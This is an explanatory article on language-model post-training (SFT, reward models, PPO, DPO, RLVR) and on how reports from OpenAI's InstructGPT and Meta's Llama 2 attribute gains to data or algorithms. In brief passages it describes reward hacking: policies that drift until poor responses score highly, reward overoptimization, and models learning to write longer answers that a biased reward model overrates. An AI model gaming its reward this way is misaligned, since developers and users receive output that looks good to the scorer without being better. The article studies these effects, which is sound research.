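# What published post-training reports reveal about where gains come from

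## How post-training works and how a gain can be attributed

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining on general text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Since 2022, developers including OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI have published reports on how they did this and how much their models' scores rose. Many reports attribute the gains to a particular ingredient, such as better data on what people prefer, a better model for scoring responses, or a better training algorithm. These ingredients differ in cost and require different work, so anyone trying to repeat a gain needs to know which of them produced it.

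Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of what post-training changes. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

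### From base model to reward model

The basic recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. As in pretraining, the penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Developers usually leave the user's prompt out of the calculation so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Human contractors wrote many of the early examples, but stronger language models now write most examples. Much of today's SFT is therefore a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

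Next the developer collects comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 2*, give the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and describes its effect on short wavelengths, while the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make one item of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank 4 to 9 responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In many newer datasets the annotator is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses.

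The comparisons then train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The developer usually starts from the SFT model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score, and $\phi$ the reward model's adjustable weights. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the difference in strength fixes how often a judge prefers one item to the other. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that the judge picks $y_c$, and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2,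 the predicted chance is 88% and the loss 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the result, so a high raw score does not indicate a good response, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Developers therefore often evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks the same way the judges did.

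### Training the policy

The language model under training is called the policy, because it acts as a rule for producing responses. What the developer wants from it is a high score without much drift from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from a set $D$ and over responses generated by the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically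 and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model will produce poor responses that still receive high scores.

Rejection sampling is the simplest of several ways to pursue this goal. The policy generates a batch of responses to each prompt (Lambert says successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more), the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best one, exactly as in SFT. The method has no explicit KL penalty, but the policy can hardly drift far in one round if it generated all the candidates itself.

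Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy in many small updates. In each update, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from each score. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO then makes tokens more probable where the result was higher than the estimate and less probable where it was lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in one update.

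DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best satisfies the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

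$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

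The loss falls as the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order change its weights the most. The policy does not need to generate any responses during training. One known weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one does so faster.

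Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so a developer can train on them without learned scores. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It used PPO with the same reward-minus-KL objective, but replaced the learned score $r_\phi$ with a check. A response earned 10 points if its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or if it obeyed a checkable instruction, and zero otherwise.

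Recent recipes chain many such stages, and each added stage is another possible source of a gain. Several developers now train specialist models for different domains and distill them into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Where preference data enters

| Method | What learns from the preference pairs | Whose responses the policy trains on | Source of the score |
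|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Reward model | Usually its own, after filtering | Reward model |
| PPO | Reward model | Its own, written during training | Reward model |
| DPO | The policy | Those already in the dataset | Implicit in the policy |
| RLVR | Nothing | Its own, written during training | Automatic check |

Comparing PPO with DPO cannot show how much of a gain came from the reward model and how much from the algorithm, because DPO has no separate reward model to hold fixed. The policy it trains is itself a reward model, since $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ assigns a score to any response. Switching from PPO to DPO also removes the value model and the new responses that the policy generates during training.

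*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms about as fairly as the methods allow. Both used the same labelled pairs and the same starting model, but PPO also trained on additional responses that the policy generated during training. The measured difference can reasonably be called a difference between algorithms, but it combines the effect of the update rule with that of the additional responses.

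A reward model can also choose or label the training examples for a method that doesn't use it again, as in rejection sampling. Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimization is a hybrid that learns from pairs, as DPO does, but also uses the difference between their reward-model scores. And when a developer refreshes a preference dataset with on-policy data, meaning responses from the model under training, DPO gains part of what distinguished PPO from it. Any resulting improvement could be credited to either better data or a better algorithm.

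### Four kinds of evidence

Published reports support their attributions in four ways, which differ a great deal in strength.

**Assertion.** Lambert and colleagues attribute Tülu 3's success to data curation, experimentation and evaluation, new methods, and better infrastructure. That list covers nearly everything the team did, and they don't say how much each item contributed. Such a claim may well be right, since developers see many runs they never publish, but outsiders can't check it.

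A **stage table** lists scores after each successive stage of training. The average for Tülu 3 405B, excluding safety tests, was 76.3 after SFT, 79.0 after DPO and 80.0 after RLVR, and the caption presents the progression as the contribution of each stage. "Contribution" is an interpretation of the measured scores, because the DPO stage introduced new data and a new loss and also trained the model for longer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score went from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. RLVR appears to have added 7.4 points, but 3.5 of those only recovered what was lost at the DPO stage. The table doesn't show how RLVR would have done directly after SFT.

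An **ablation** changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. PPO needs a value model even in RLVR, and Lambert and colleagues compared two starting points for it, a general reward model and the DPO-trained policy, across a range of KL penalties on grade-school mathematics. Starting from the reward model gave better results, both on those problems and on the wider average. Preference data can therefore help even where an automatic check supplies the reward, which a table of scores by training stage would not have shown. The result holds only for the setting tested, and another base model or task might give a different one.

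**Factorial experiment.** This varies two ingredients together and fills in every combination. A good example predates chat assistants. PPO had earned its reputation by beating an older algorithm, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), at controlling simulated robots. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained a set of refinements that the TRPO baselines lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They ran each algorithm with and without refinements of this kind, training at least 80 agents per combination. On the task of making a humanoid figure walk, the average rewards were:

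| | Without refinements | With refinements |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 586 | 1030 |
| PPO | 674 | 806 |

In the published comparison, PPO scored 806 and TRPO 586, and the difference was credited to PPO. When both algorithms had the refinements, TRPO won easily. PPO still led on the other two tasks, but by less than the refinements added. The study covers small control networks and settles nothing about language models, but it does show how much of an algorithm's apparent advantage can come from details in its code.

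Ivison and colleagues ran a factorial experiment, training language models with both PPO and DPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO's average score was 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO's, depending on the dataset. An ablation on only one dataset would not have shown this variation.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a developer replaces both the preference data and the training algorithm, and tests every combination. The scores are invented:

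| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 | 61 |
| New data | 64 | 69 |

Together, the data and the algorithm raise the score from 60 to 69, a gain of 9 points. If the developer counts the data first, the score goes from 60 to 64 to 69, and the developer credits 4 points to the data and 5 to the algorithm. If the developer counts the algorithm first, the score goes from 60 to 61 to 69, and the algorithm is credited with 1 point and the data with 8. Both accounts use correct measurements and add up to 9.

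The accounts disagree because the two changes help each other. Alone they add 4 points and 1 point, but together they add 9. Each account credits the extra 4 points to whichever change came second. When two changes duplicate each other, the first gets more credit instead. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a paper on investment returns, contains a case in which whichever of two features comes first gets all the credit.

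Ablations alone do not show how much each change contributed to a gain. For example, new data and a new algorithm might together raise a score by 9 points. Removing only the new data from the finished recipe lowers the score by 8 points, and removing only the new algorithm lowers it by 5, for a total of 13. Adding each change separately to the old recipe produces gains that total only 5.

A stage table is weaker still, since it records only one path and leaves a cell of the grid empty. The developer who publishes 60, 64 and 69 has not reported the new algorithm's score with the old data. With the same published figures, the data looks like the larger cause on average if the missing score is 61, and the algorithm does if it is 66.

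Averaging over all possible orders avoids having to choose one. In the example, the data then gets 6 points, the average of 4 and 8, and the algorithm gets 3, the average of 5 and 1. This average is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total gain; ingredients that contribute equally get equal shares; an ingredient that never contributes gets nothing; and shares computed for two separate scores add up to the shares for their sum.

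This method captures interactions between ingredients by testing every combination of them, each in its own training run. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the method to the settings of machine-learning systems and contrasts it with the usual practice of switching settings one by one. Two ingredients need 4 runs, four need 16 and ten need 1,024, before any repeats to allow for chance, so the method soon becomes impractical with large models.

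The average is also not always the number a team needs. A team deciding whether to buy the new data should expect a gain of 4 points if it must keep its old algorithm and 8 if it already has the new one, rather than 6. Data therefore produced two thirds of the gain when averaged over both orders, but not in either order alone. A share of the gain is undefined unless the report states which recipe it started from, what it held fixed and how it divided the points that the changes produced jointly.

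## How InstructGPT's gains divide between demonstrations and comparisons

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists InstructGPT's recipe as the standard one of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI started from GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). About 40 contractors, most of them in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the demonstrations (example responses for SFT) and the comparisons (rankings for the reward model).

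| Training set | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 33,000 ranked prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. The SFT set has 13,000 prompts but fewer distinct tasks, because OpenAI made several prompts from a single instruction by swapping its worked examples.

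OpenAI trained two versions with PPO. One of them, PPO-ptx, was also trained on GPT-3's pretraining text, and Ouyang and colleagues usually mean this version when they write "InstructGPT".

### The ladder of preference

In the main test, labelers compared each model's responses with those of the 175B SFT model, using prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. The PPO models did best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples, and plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues show most of these differences only in charts, where the SFT baseline is 50% by definition. For the step from SFT to PPO, they report in the text that InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the baseline, plus or minus 2 points.

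Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the example prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. This well-known result is evidence for post-training as a whole, because the small model had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the models had not simply learned the preferences of the people who trained them.

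The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough division of the 175B model's gain by treating a win rate $w$ as a difference in strength of $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. On this scale, InstructGPT leads GPT-3 by 1.73 and the SFT model by 1.02. That leaves 0.72, or 41% of the total, for the demonstrations. Within the reported margins of error, the demonstrations' share could be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

Even that range is too precise, because the same arithmetic implies that the SFT model would narrowly lose to GPT-3 with the example prompt, whereas it wins in the charts. Either labelers' preferences do not fit on a single scale or the evaluations differed, and either way subtracting one win rate from another is unreliable. Each stage probably contributed a good deal without dominating.

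The division looks quite different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, 25% of the 175B GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, against 27% after SFT and 75% after PPO (69% for PPO-ptx). By these figures, the demonstrations contributed almost nothing. However, the figures come from an automatic grader, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge overstated the PPO models' gains. Human graders judged InstructGPT's answers true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's.

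### Changing the demonstrations

The closest thing to an ablation of the data is a comparison of the SFT baseline with two other fine-tuned versions of the 175B GPT-3. OpenAI trained one on FLAN and the other on T0, both collections of public language-processing tasks phrased as instructions. All three models share a base model and a supervised training method, and differ mainly in their training data.

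Against the SFT baseline, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which understates a loss rate of about 70%. The baseline's margin over these models is about as large as InstructGPT's margin over the baseline. On these prompts, replacing public tasks with OpenAI's own demonstrations therefore helped roughly as much as everything done between SFT and PPO.

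The comparison doesn't show which property of the demonstrations mattered. Ouyang and colleagues point to the mix of tasks, since classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. But the responses also came from different writers, and the contractors who wrote OpenAI's demonstrations were on the same team that judged the results. The amount of training also differed, with the FLAN and T0 models each trained on about a million examples without repeats and the SFT model trained on its 13,000 examples sixteen times. The number of examples is unlikely to be the explanation, since the FLAN model's reward score levelled off after 400,000.

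InstructGPT itself beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%. These figures are less useful for dividing the gains, because they combine the effect of different demonstrations with the effects of the comparisons, the reward model and PPO.

### What arrived between SFT and PPO

The 73.4% win rate reflects the combined effect of new human labels, a reward model trained on them, and a new algorithm. OpenAI reported no model that used the new labels without the other two changes. It could, for example, have kept the old algorithm and fine-tuned the SFT model on the top-ranked response to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues mention similar methods as ideas for later work.

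Several less visible changes came along as well:

- **Prompts.** Nearly nine in ten SFT prompts came from labelers, while every PPO prompt came from a customer, as did the test prompts. Some of the gain may come from practice on the right kind of request.
- **Starting point.** PPO did not start from the SFT model in the charts. It started from a separate one, which OpenAI had trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.
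- **Compute.** Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day). Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, about twelve times as much.

Both figures are tiny beside the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of GPT-3's pretraining. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of the models, OpenAI reasoned from this small share that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it.

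The SFT model's results also depend partly on the comparisons. The model began to overfit after one pass, with its loss on held-out demonstrations rising, but OpenAI kept training because further passes raised both the reward model's score and human ratings. It chose the final SFT model by reward model score, and used the same score to choose the example prompt for GPT-3 and the FLAN and T0 checkpoints. The comparisons therefore influenced every model ranked above plain GPT-3, and a developer with only demonstrations might have stopped at a weaker SFT model.

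OpenAI properly ablated one part of the algorithm, the pretraining text that PPO-ptx adds to PPO. Without that text, PPO weakened some older abilities. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 175B model's score with examples in the prompt fell from 69.8 for GPT-3 to 52.0. PPO-ptx, with the same labels and reward model, scored 69.9. In the 1.3B model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual value did not restore the lost performance. Adding the pretraining text hardly changed labelers' preferences, so it accounts for the recovered benchmark scores but little of the 73.4%.

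*AlpacaFarm* (2023) makes some of the missing comparisons at a smaller scale. It fine-tunes LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model, on 10,000 demonstrations, then applies several methods to the same set of human preferences. Human judges compared the resulting models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no post-training | 6.5 |
| SFT | 44.3 |
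| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred responses | 37.9 |
| SFT, then rejection sampling | 45.7 |
| SFT, then picking the best of 1,024 responses at answer time | 50.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1 |

Here the gain from the labels depended mostly on the training method. Imitating the preferred responses made the model worse, and rejection sampling gained 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. PPO gained 10.8 points. Both PPO and rejection sampling learned from a reward model, so the 9.4-point difference between them comes from the algorithm, at least in this setting. Part of PPO's gain may come from length, because the judges liked longer answers and PPO produced them.

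Demonstrations account for 37.8 of the 48.6 points between the base model and PPO, a far larger share than the rough estimate for InstructGPT. The two results come from different base models, test prompts and measurement scales, so neither share can be used as an estimate of the other.

OpenAI's customers were not using the models in the paper. OpenAI noted in its announcement that the deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback data but with a "similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the discussion under it use OpenAI's later documentation to identify that method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The first deployed model trained with PPO was text-davinci-003. The announcement contains no scores comparing the two methods on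 the same base model, which would have helped considerably in separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the labels.

### How much better could the reward model have been?

Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6B reward model to train the policies of all three sizes. Larger reward models could have reached a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but training at 175B was less stable and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. They report that in preliminary experiments the 6B reward models led to "equally strong" PPO models, but give no numbers. Using one reward model makes the policies easier to compare across sizes, but the published results include no test of whether a better reward model would have produced a better InstructGPT.

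Later experiments ran that kind of test with an artificial judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model replaces human labelers, and smaller reward models learn from its choices. With the policy held at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the gold score the policy reached changed smoothly with reward model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also varies the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, and the noise in the labels, and finds that one form of curve fits the gains well. Reward model quality matters in these simulations, though an artificial judge doesn't have the changing standards of 40 human labelers.

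The available evidence for InstructGPT is how accurately its reward models predict labelers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

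It is tempting to conclude that the reward model had reached its ceiling, since it predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a colleague would. But agreement between two people is not the limit on accuracy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual idealization, in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Suppose a fraction $p$ of that population prefers the more popular of two responses. Two random labelers then agree with probability

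$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

while a reward model that always picks the more popular response matches a random labeler with probability $p$. The second number is larger whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0.5 and 1.

If labelers were equally divided on every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that the probability $p$ of a labeler choosing the more popular response is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would then score 84%, leaving more than 11 points of room for improvement. If instead labelers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would still be 72.6%, but no reward model could beat that figure, leaving almost no room for improvement. Telling these cases apart requires several labels for the same pair, and to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

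Noisy labels don't always produce an equally noisy reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of the training data and found that performance held steady up to a point. The swaps made the reward models less confident, but a model that gives the better response a 60% chance of being preferred ranks the pair as correctly as one that gives it 90%. A reward model can therefore learn the majority's preference from individual labelers who often disagree with it. InstructGPT's could judge responses better than its 72.4% accuracy at predicting individual labelers' choices suggests.

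The 2.8-point drop on held-out labelers is a more concrete sign of room for improvement, since a wider pool of labelers might reduce it. OpenAI also asked labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even a reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would therefore have trained PPO toward slightly different priorities from those used in the evaluations. OpenAI did not report how accuracy changed with the number of comparisons, which Meta studied the following year with a much larger set for Llama 2.

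## Llama 2 and the claim that a better reward model makes a better chatbot

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 as the post-trained version of its Llama 2 base models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. According to *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta put far more effort into comparisons than into demonstrations. It stopped collecting SFT examples at 27,540, but collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and gained practice, and the last three made up 45% of the total. Meta did not publish what the comparisons cost, but *Llama 2 follow-up*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter from the days after the release, estimates about $8 million.

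Annotators wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses from different versions of the model. They also marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). OpenAI had asked for rankings of up to nine responses, but Meta preferred pairs because they allowed a wider variety of prompts for the same effort. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately. For the safety set, annotators tried to provoke unsafe answers.

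### Why Meta moved its effort to comparisons

Meta changed its plan after checking 180 examples and finding that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those its annotators had written. Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that Meta had originally planned to collect 100,000 more demonstrations and only "a bit of preference" data. A few weeks into the project, human evaluators preferred the model's answers to the annotators' most of the time.

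Touvron and colleagues explain why comparisons might improve a model more than demonstrations do. A model that imitates written answers also imitates the careless ones, and it can't write better than the best annotators. But judging is easier than writing, and a person who writes terrible haiku can still pick the better of two. Comparisons can therefore make bad answers rarer and encourage answers that no annotator could have written. The argument is plausible, and InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over its SFT baseline is consistent with it, though Meta reported no run that spent the same money on more demonstrations.

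The podcast's hosts asked Scialom how much of the post-training improvement came from demonstrations and how much from preference annotation. He answered "100% to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training on preference data through a reward model). He then added that RLHF can't start without a model that already answers questions, for which Meta had needed about 10,000 demonstrations. Since RLHF depends on those demonstrations, 100% can't be its share of the gain, and his answer makes more sense as advice on which kind of data to buy next.

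### How accurate the reward models were

Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each, using its own comparisons and a selection from about 1.5 million public ones. The table shows the helpfulness model's accuracy (%) on Meta's held-out helpfulness pairs and the safety model's on its held-out safety pairs, grouped by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response.

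| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the pairs it is tested on, so the 63.2% that Meta's helpfulness model scored on Meta's own pairs is hard to compare with the 72.4% of InstructGPT's reward models. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's public helpfulness data and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset, though Meta had also trained it on public data of this kind. GPT-4, prompted to pick the better answer, scored only 58.6% on Meta's helpfulness pairs. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a report on another family of chat models, gives about 65% on its own internal test set.

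Meta's preference pairs also became harder to judge during the project. As the chat model improved, both responses in a pair were more often good, and annotators marked more pairs as nearly equal. A reward model could therefore get better at judging without its accuracy rising on the newest batch.

Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the chat model. They don't test this, and rejection sampling gives some reason to doubt it, because it requires picking the best of many responses from a single model, and the top candidates may differ only slightly.

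Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing set of comparisons to see whether more data would help. Larger models were more accurate with the same data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. This is good evidence that more annotation would have produced more accurate reward models. It is weaker evidence that the amount of data alone caused the improvement, because each added batch was also newer, with responses from a later chat model.

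The paper's appendix contains a proper ablation of the reward model's loss. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. A margin of 1 raises the loss for two equal scores from 0.69 to 1.31, so training pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart. Meta tried a small margin, from 0 to 1, and a large one, from 0 to 3.

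| Margin | Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs (%) | Accuracy on nearly equal pairs (%) | Accuracy on all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The overall gain is at most half a point. Meta held out 1,000 examples per batch, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs, and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Testing all three variants on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than those errors suggest, but the benefit is still small. Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3.

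A second ablation shows that a reward model can improve in an important way with little change in its average accuracy. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that trains it to recognise unsafe responses directly. Average accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The second gain matters far more to a developer trying to keep unsafe answers out of training.

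### Does higher accuracy make a better chat model?

Touvron and colleagues call reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the chat model's final performance. They write that, if nothing else changes, any gain in the reward model "can be directly translated" into a better Llama 2-Chat. They argue that chat models are hard to evaluate, whereas ranking two responses is unambiguous. This makes accuracy easier to measure, but it doesn't show that gains in accuracy carry over to the chat model.

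A simple model of rejection sampling supports the claim under certain conditions. Suppose that quality and reward scores are normally distributed across the policy's responses to a prompt, with correlation $\rho$ between them. Picking the highest-scoring of $K$ responses then raises expected quality by

$$\Delta q = \rho \, c_K \, \sigma_q$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread in quality and $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten responses). The reward model ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. Higher accuracy means a higher $\rho$, and a higher $\rho$ means a better choice. If the annotators' labels are taken as the truth, the margin's improvement from 62.5% to 63.0% raises $\rho$ from 0.38 to 0.40 and the gain in quality by about 4%. A human evaluation would struggle to detect so small a difference.

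The conclusion depends on the errors being random. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, the chat model will learn to write them, even though the error may barely lower the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Two reward models with the same accuracy can then produce quite different chat models. It is also hard to change a reward model's accuracy while holding everything else equal. The margin term, for example, made the scores more extreme, and Touvron and colleagues note that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

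Testing the claim would require training the same policy on the same prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the reward model, and having people compare the results. Touvron and colleagues report no such experiment. Their tests of the margin, the safety term, the amount of data and the size of the reward model measure only the reward model's accuracy.

The closest experiment on the chat model varied its training data instead of the reward model. Meta fine-tuned six versions of Llama 2 on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and left the average helpfulness score unchanged. Meta used its own reward models here only to produce these scores.

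Other groups have since changed the reward model while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that benchmark averages after PPO differed clearly depending on the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the largest reward model gave the best chat results, but a higher score on a public test of reward models didn't reliably mean a better chat model. Ivison and colleagues made a similar comparison and found smaller effects overall.

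### What changed between versions

Meta trained five RLHF versions of Llama 2, V1 to V5. Each used a newly trained reward model and more comparisons and prompts than the last. The prompts also became harder, because Meta asked annotators to start with simple ones and gradually increase the difficulty. The training method and the pool of responses changed less often.

| Version | Training method | Responses available for training | Other reported changes |
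|---|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Rejection sampling | Best samples from the preceding model | |
| V3 | Rejection sampling | Best samples from V2 only | Some abilities declined, including rhyming |
| V4 | Rejection sampling | Best samples from all earlier versions | Ghost Attention added after V3 |
| V5 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Best samples from all earlier versions, then PPO's own | |

Meta added PPO only at the end, so it can't explain any of the progress up to V4. That favours Meta's emphasis on preference data, but each round of rejection sampling also trains on responses from a better model than the last, which could raise quality even with the same reward model throughout. Repeating the rounds with V1's reward model would have measured this effect, but Meta reported no such run.

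PPO's contribution is also hard to isolate. Meta applied it to a model that had just been through rejection sampling, so comparing scores before and after PPO would show the value of an additional stage, but not whether PPO is better than rejection sampling. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the two methods become more alike when a developer repeatedly draws new samples from an updated model.

The smaller models' gains also came partly from distillation. Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70B model and fine-tuned the smaller models on its best responses. Meta left the effect of this distillation for later study.

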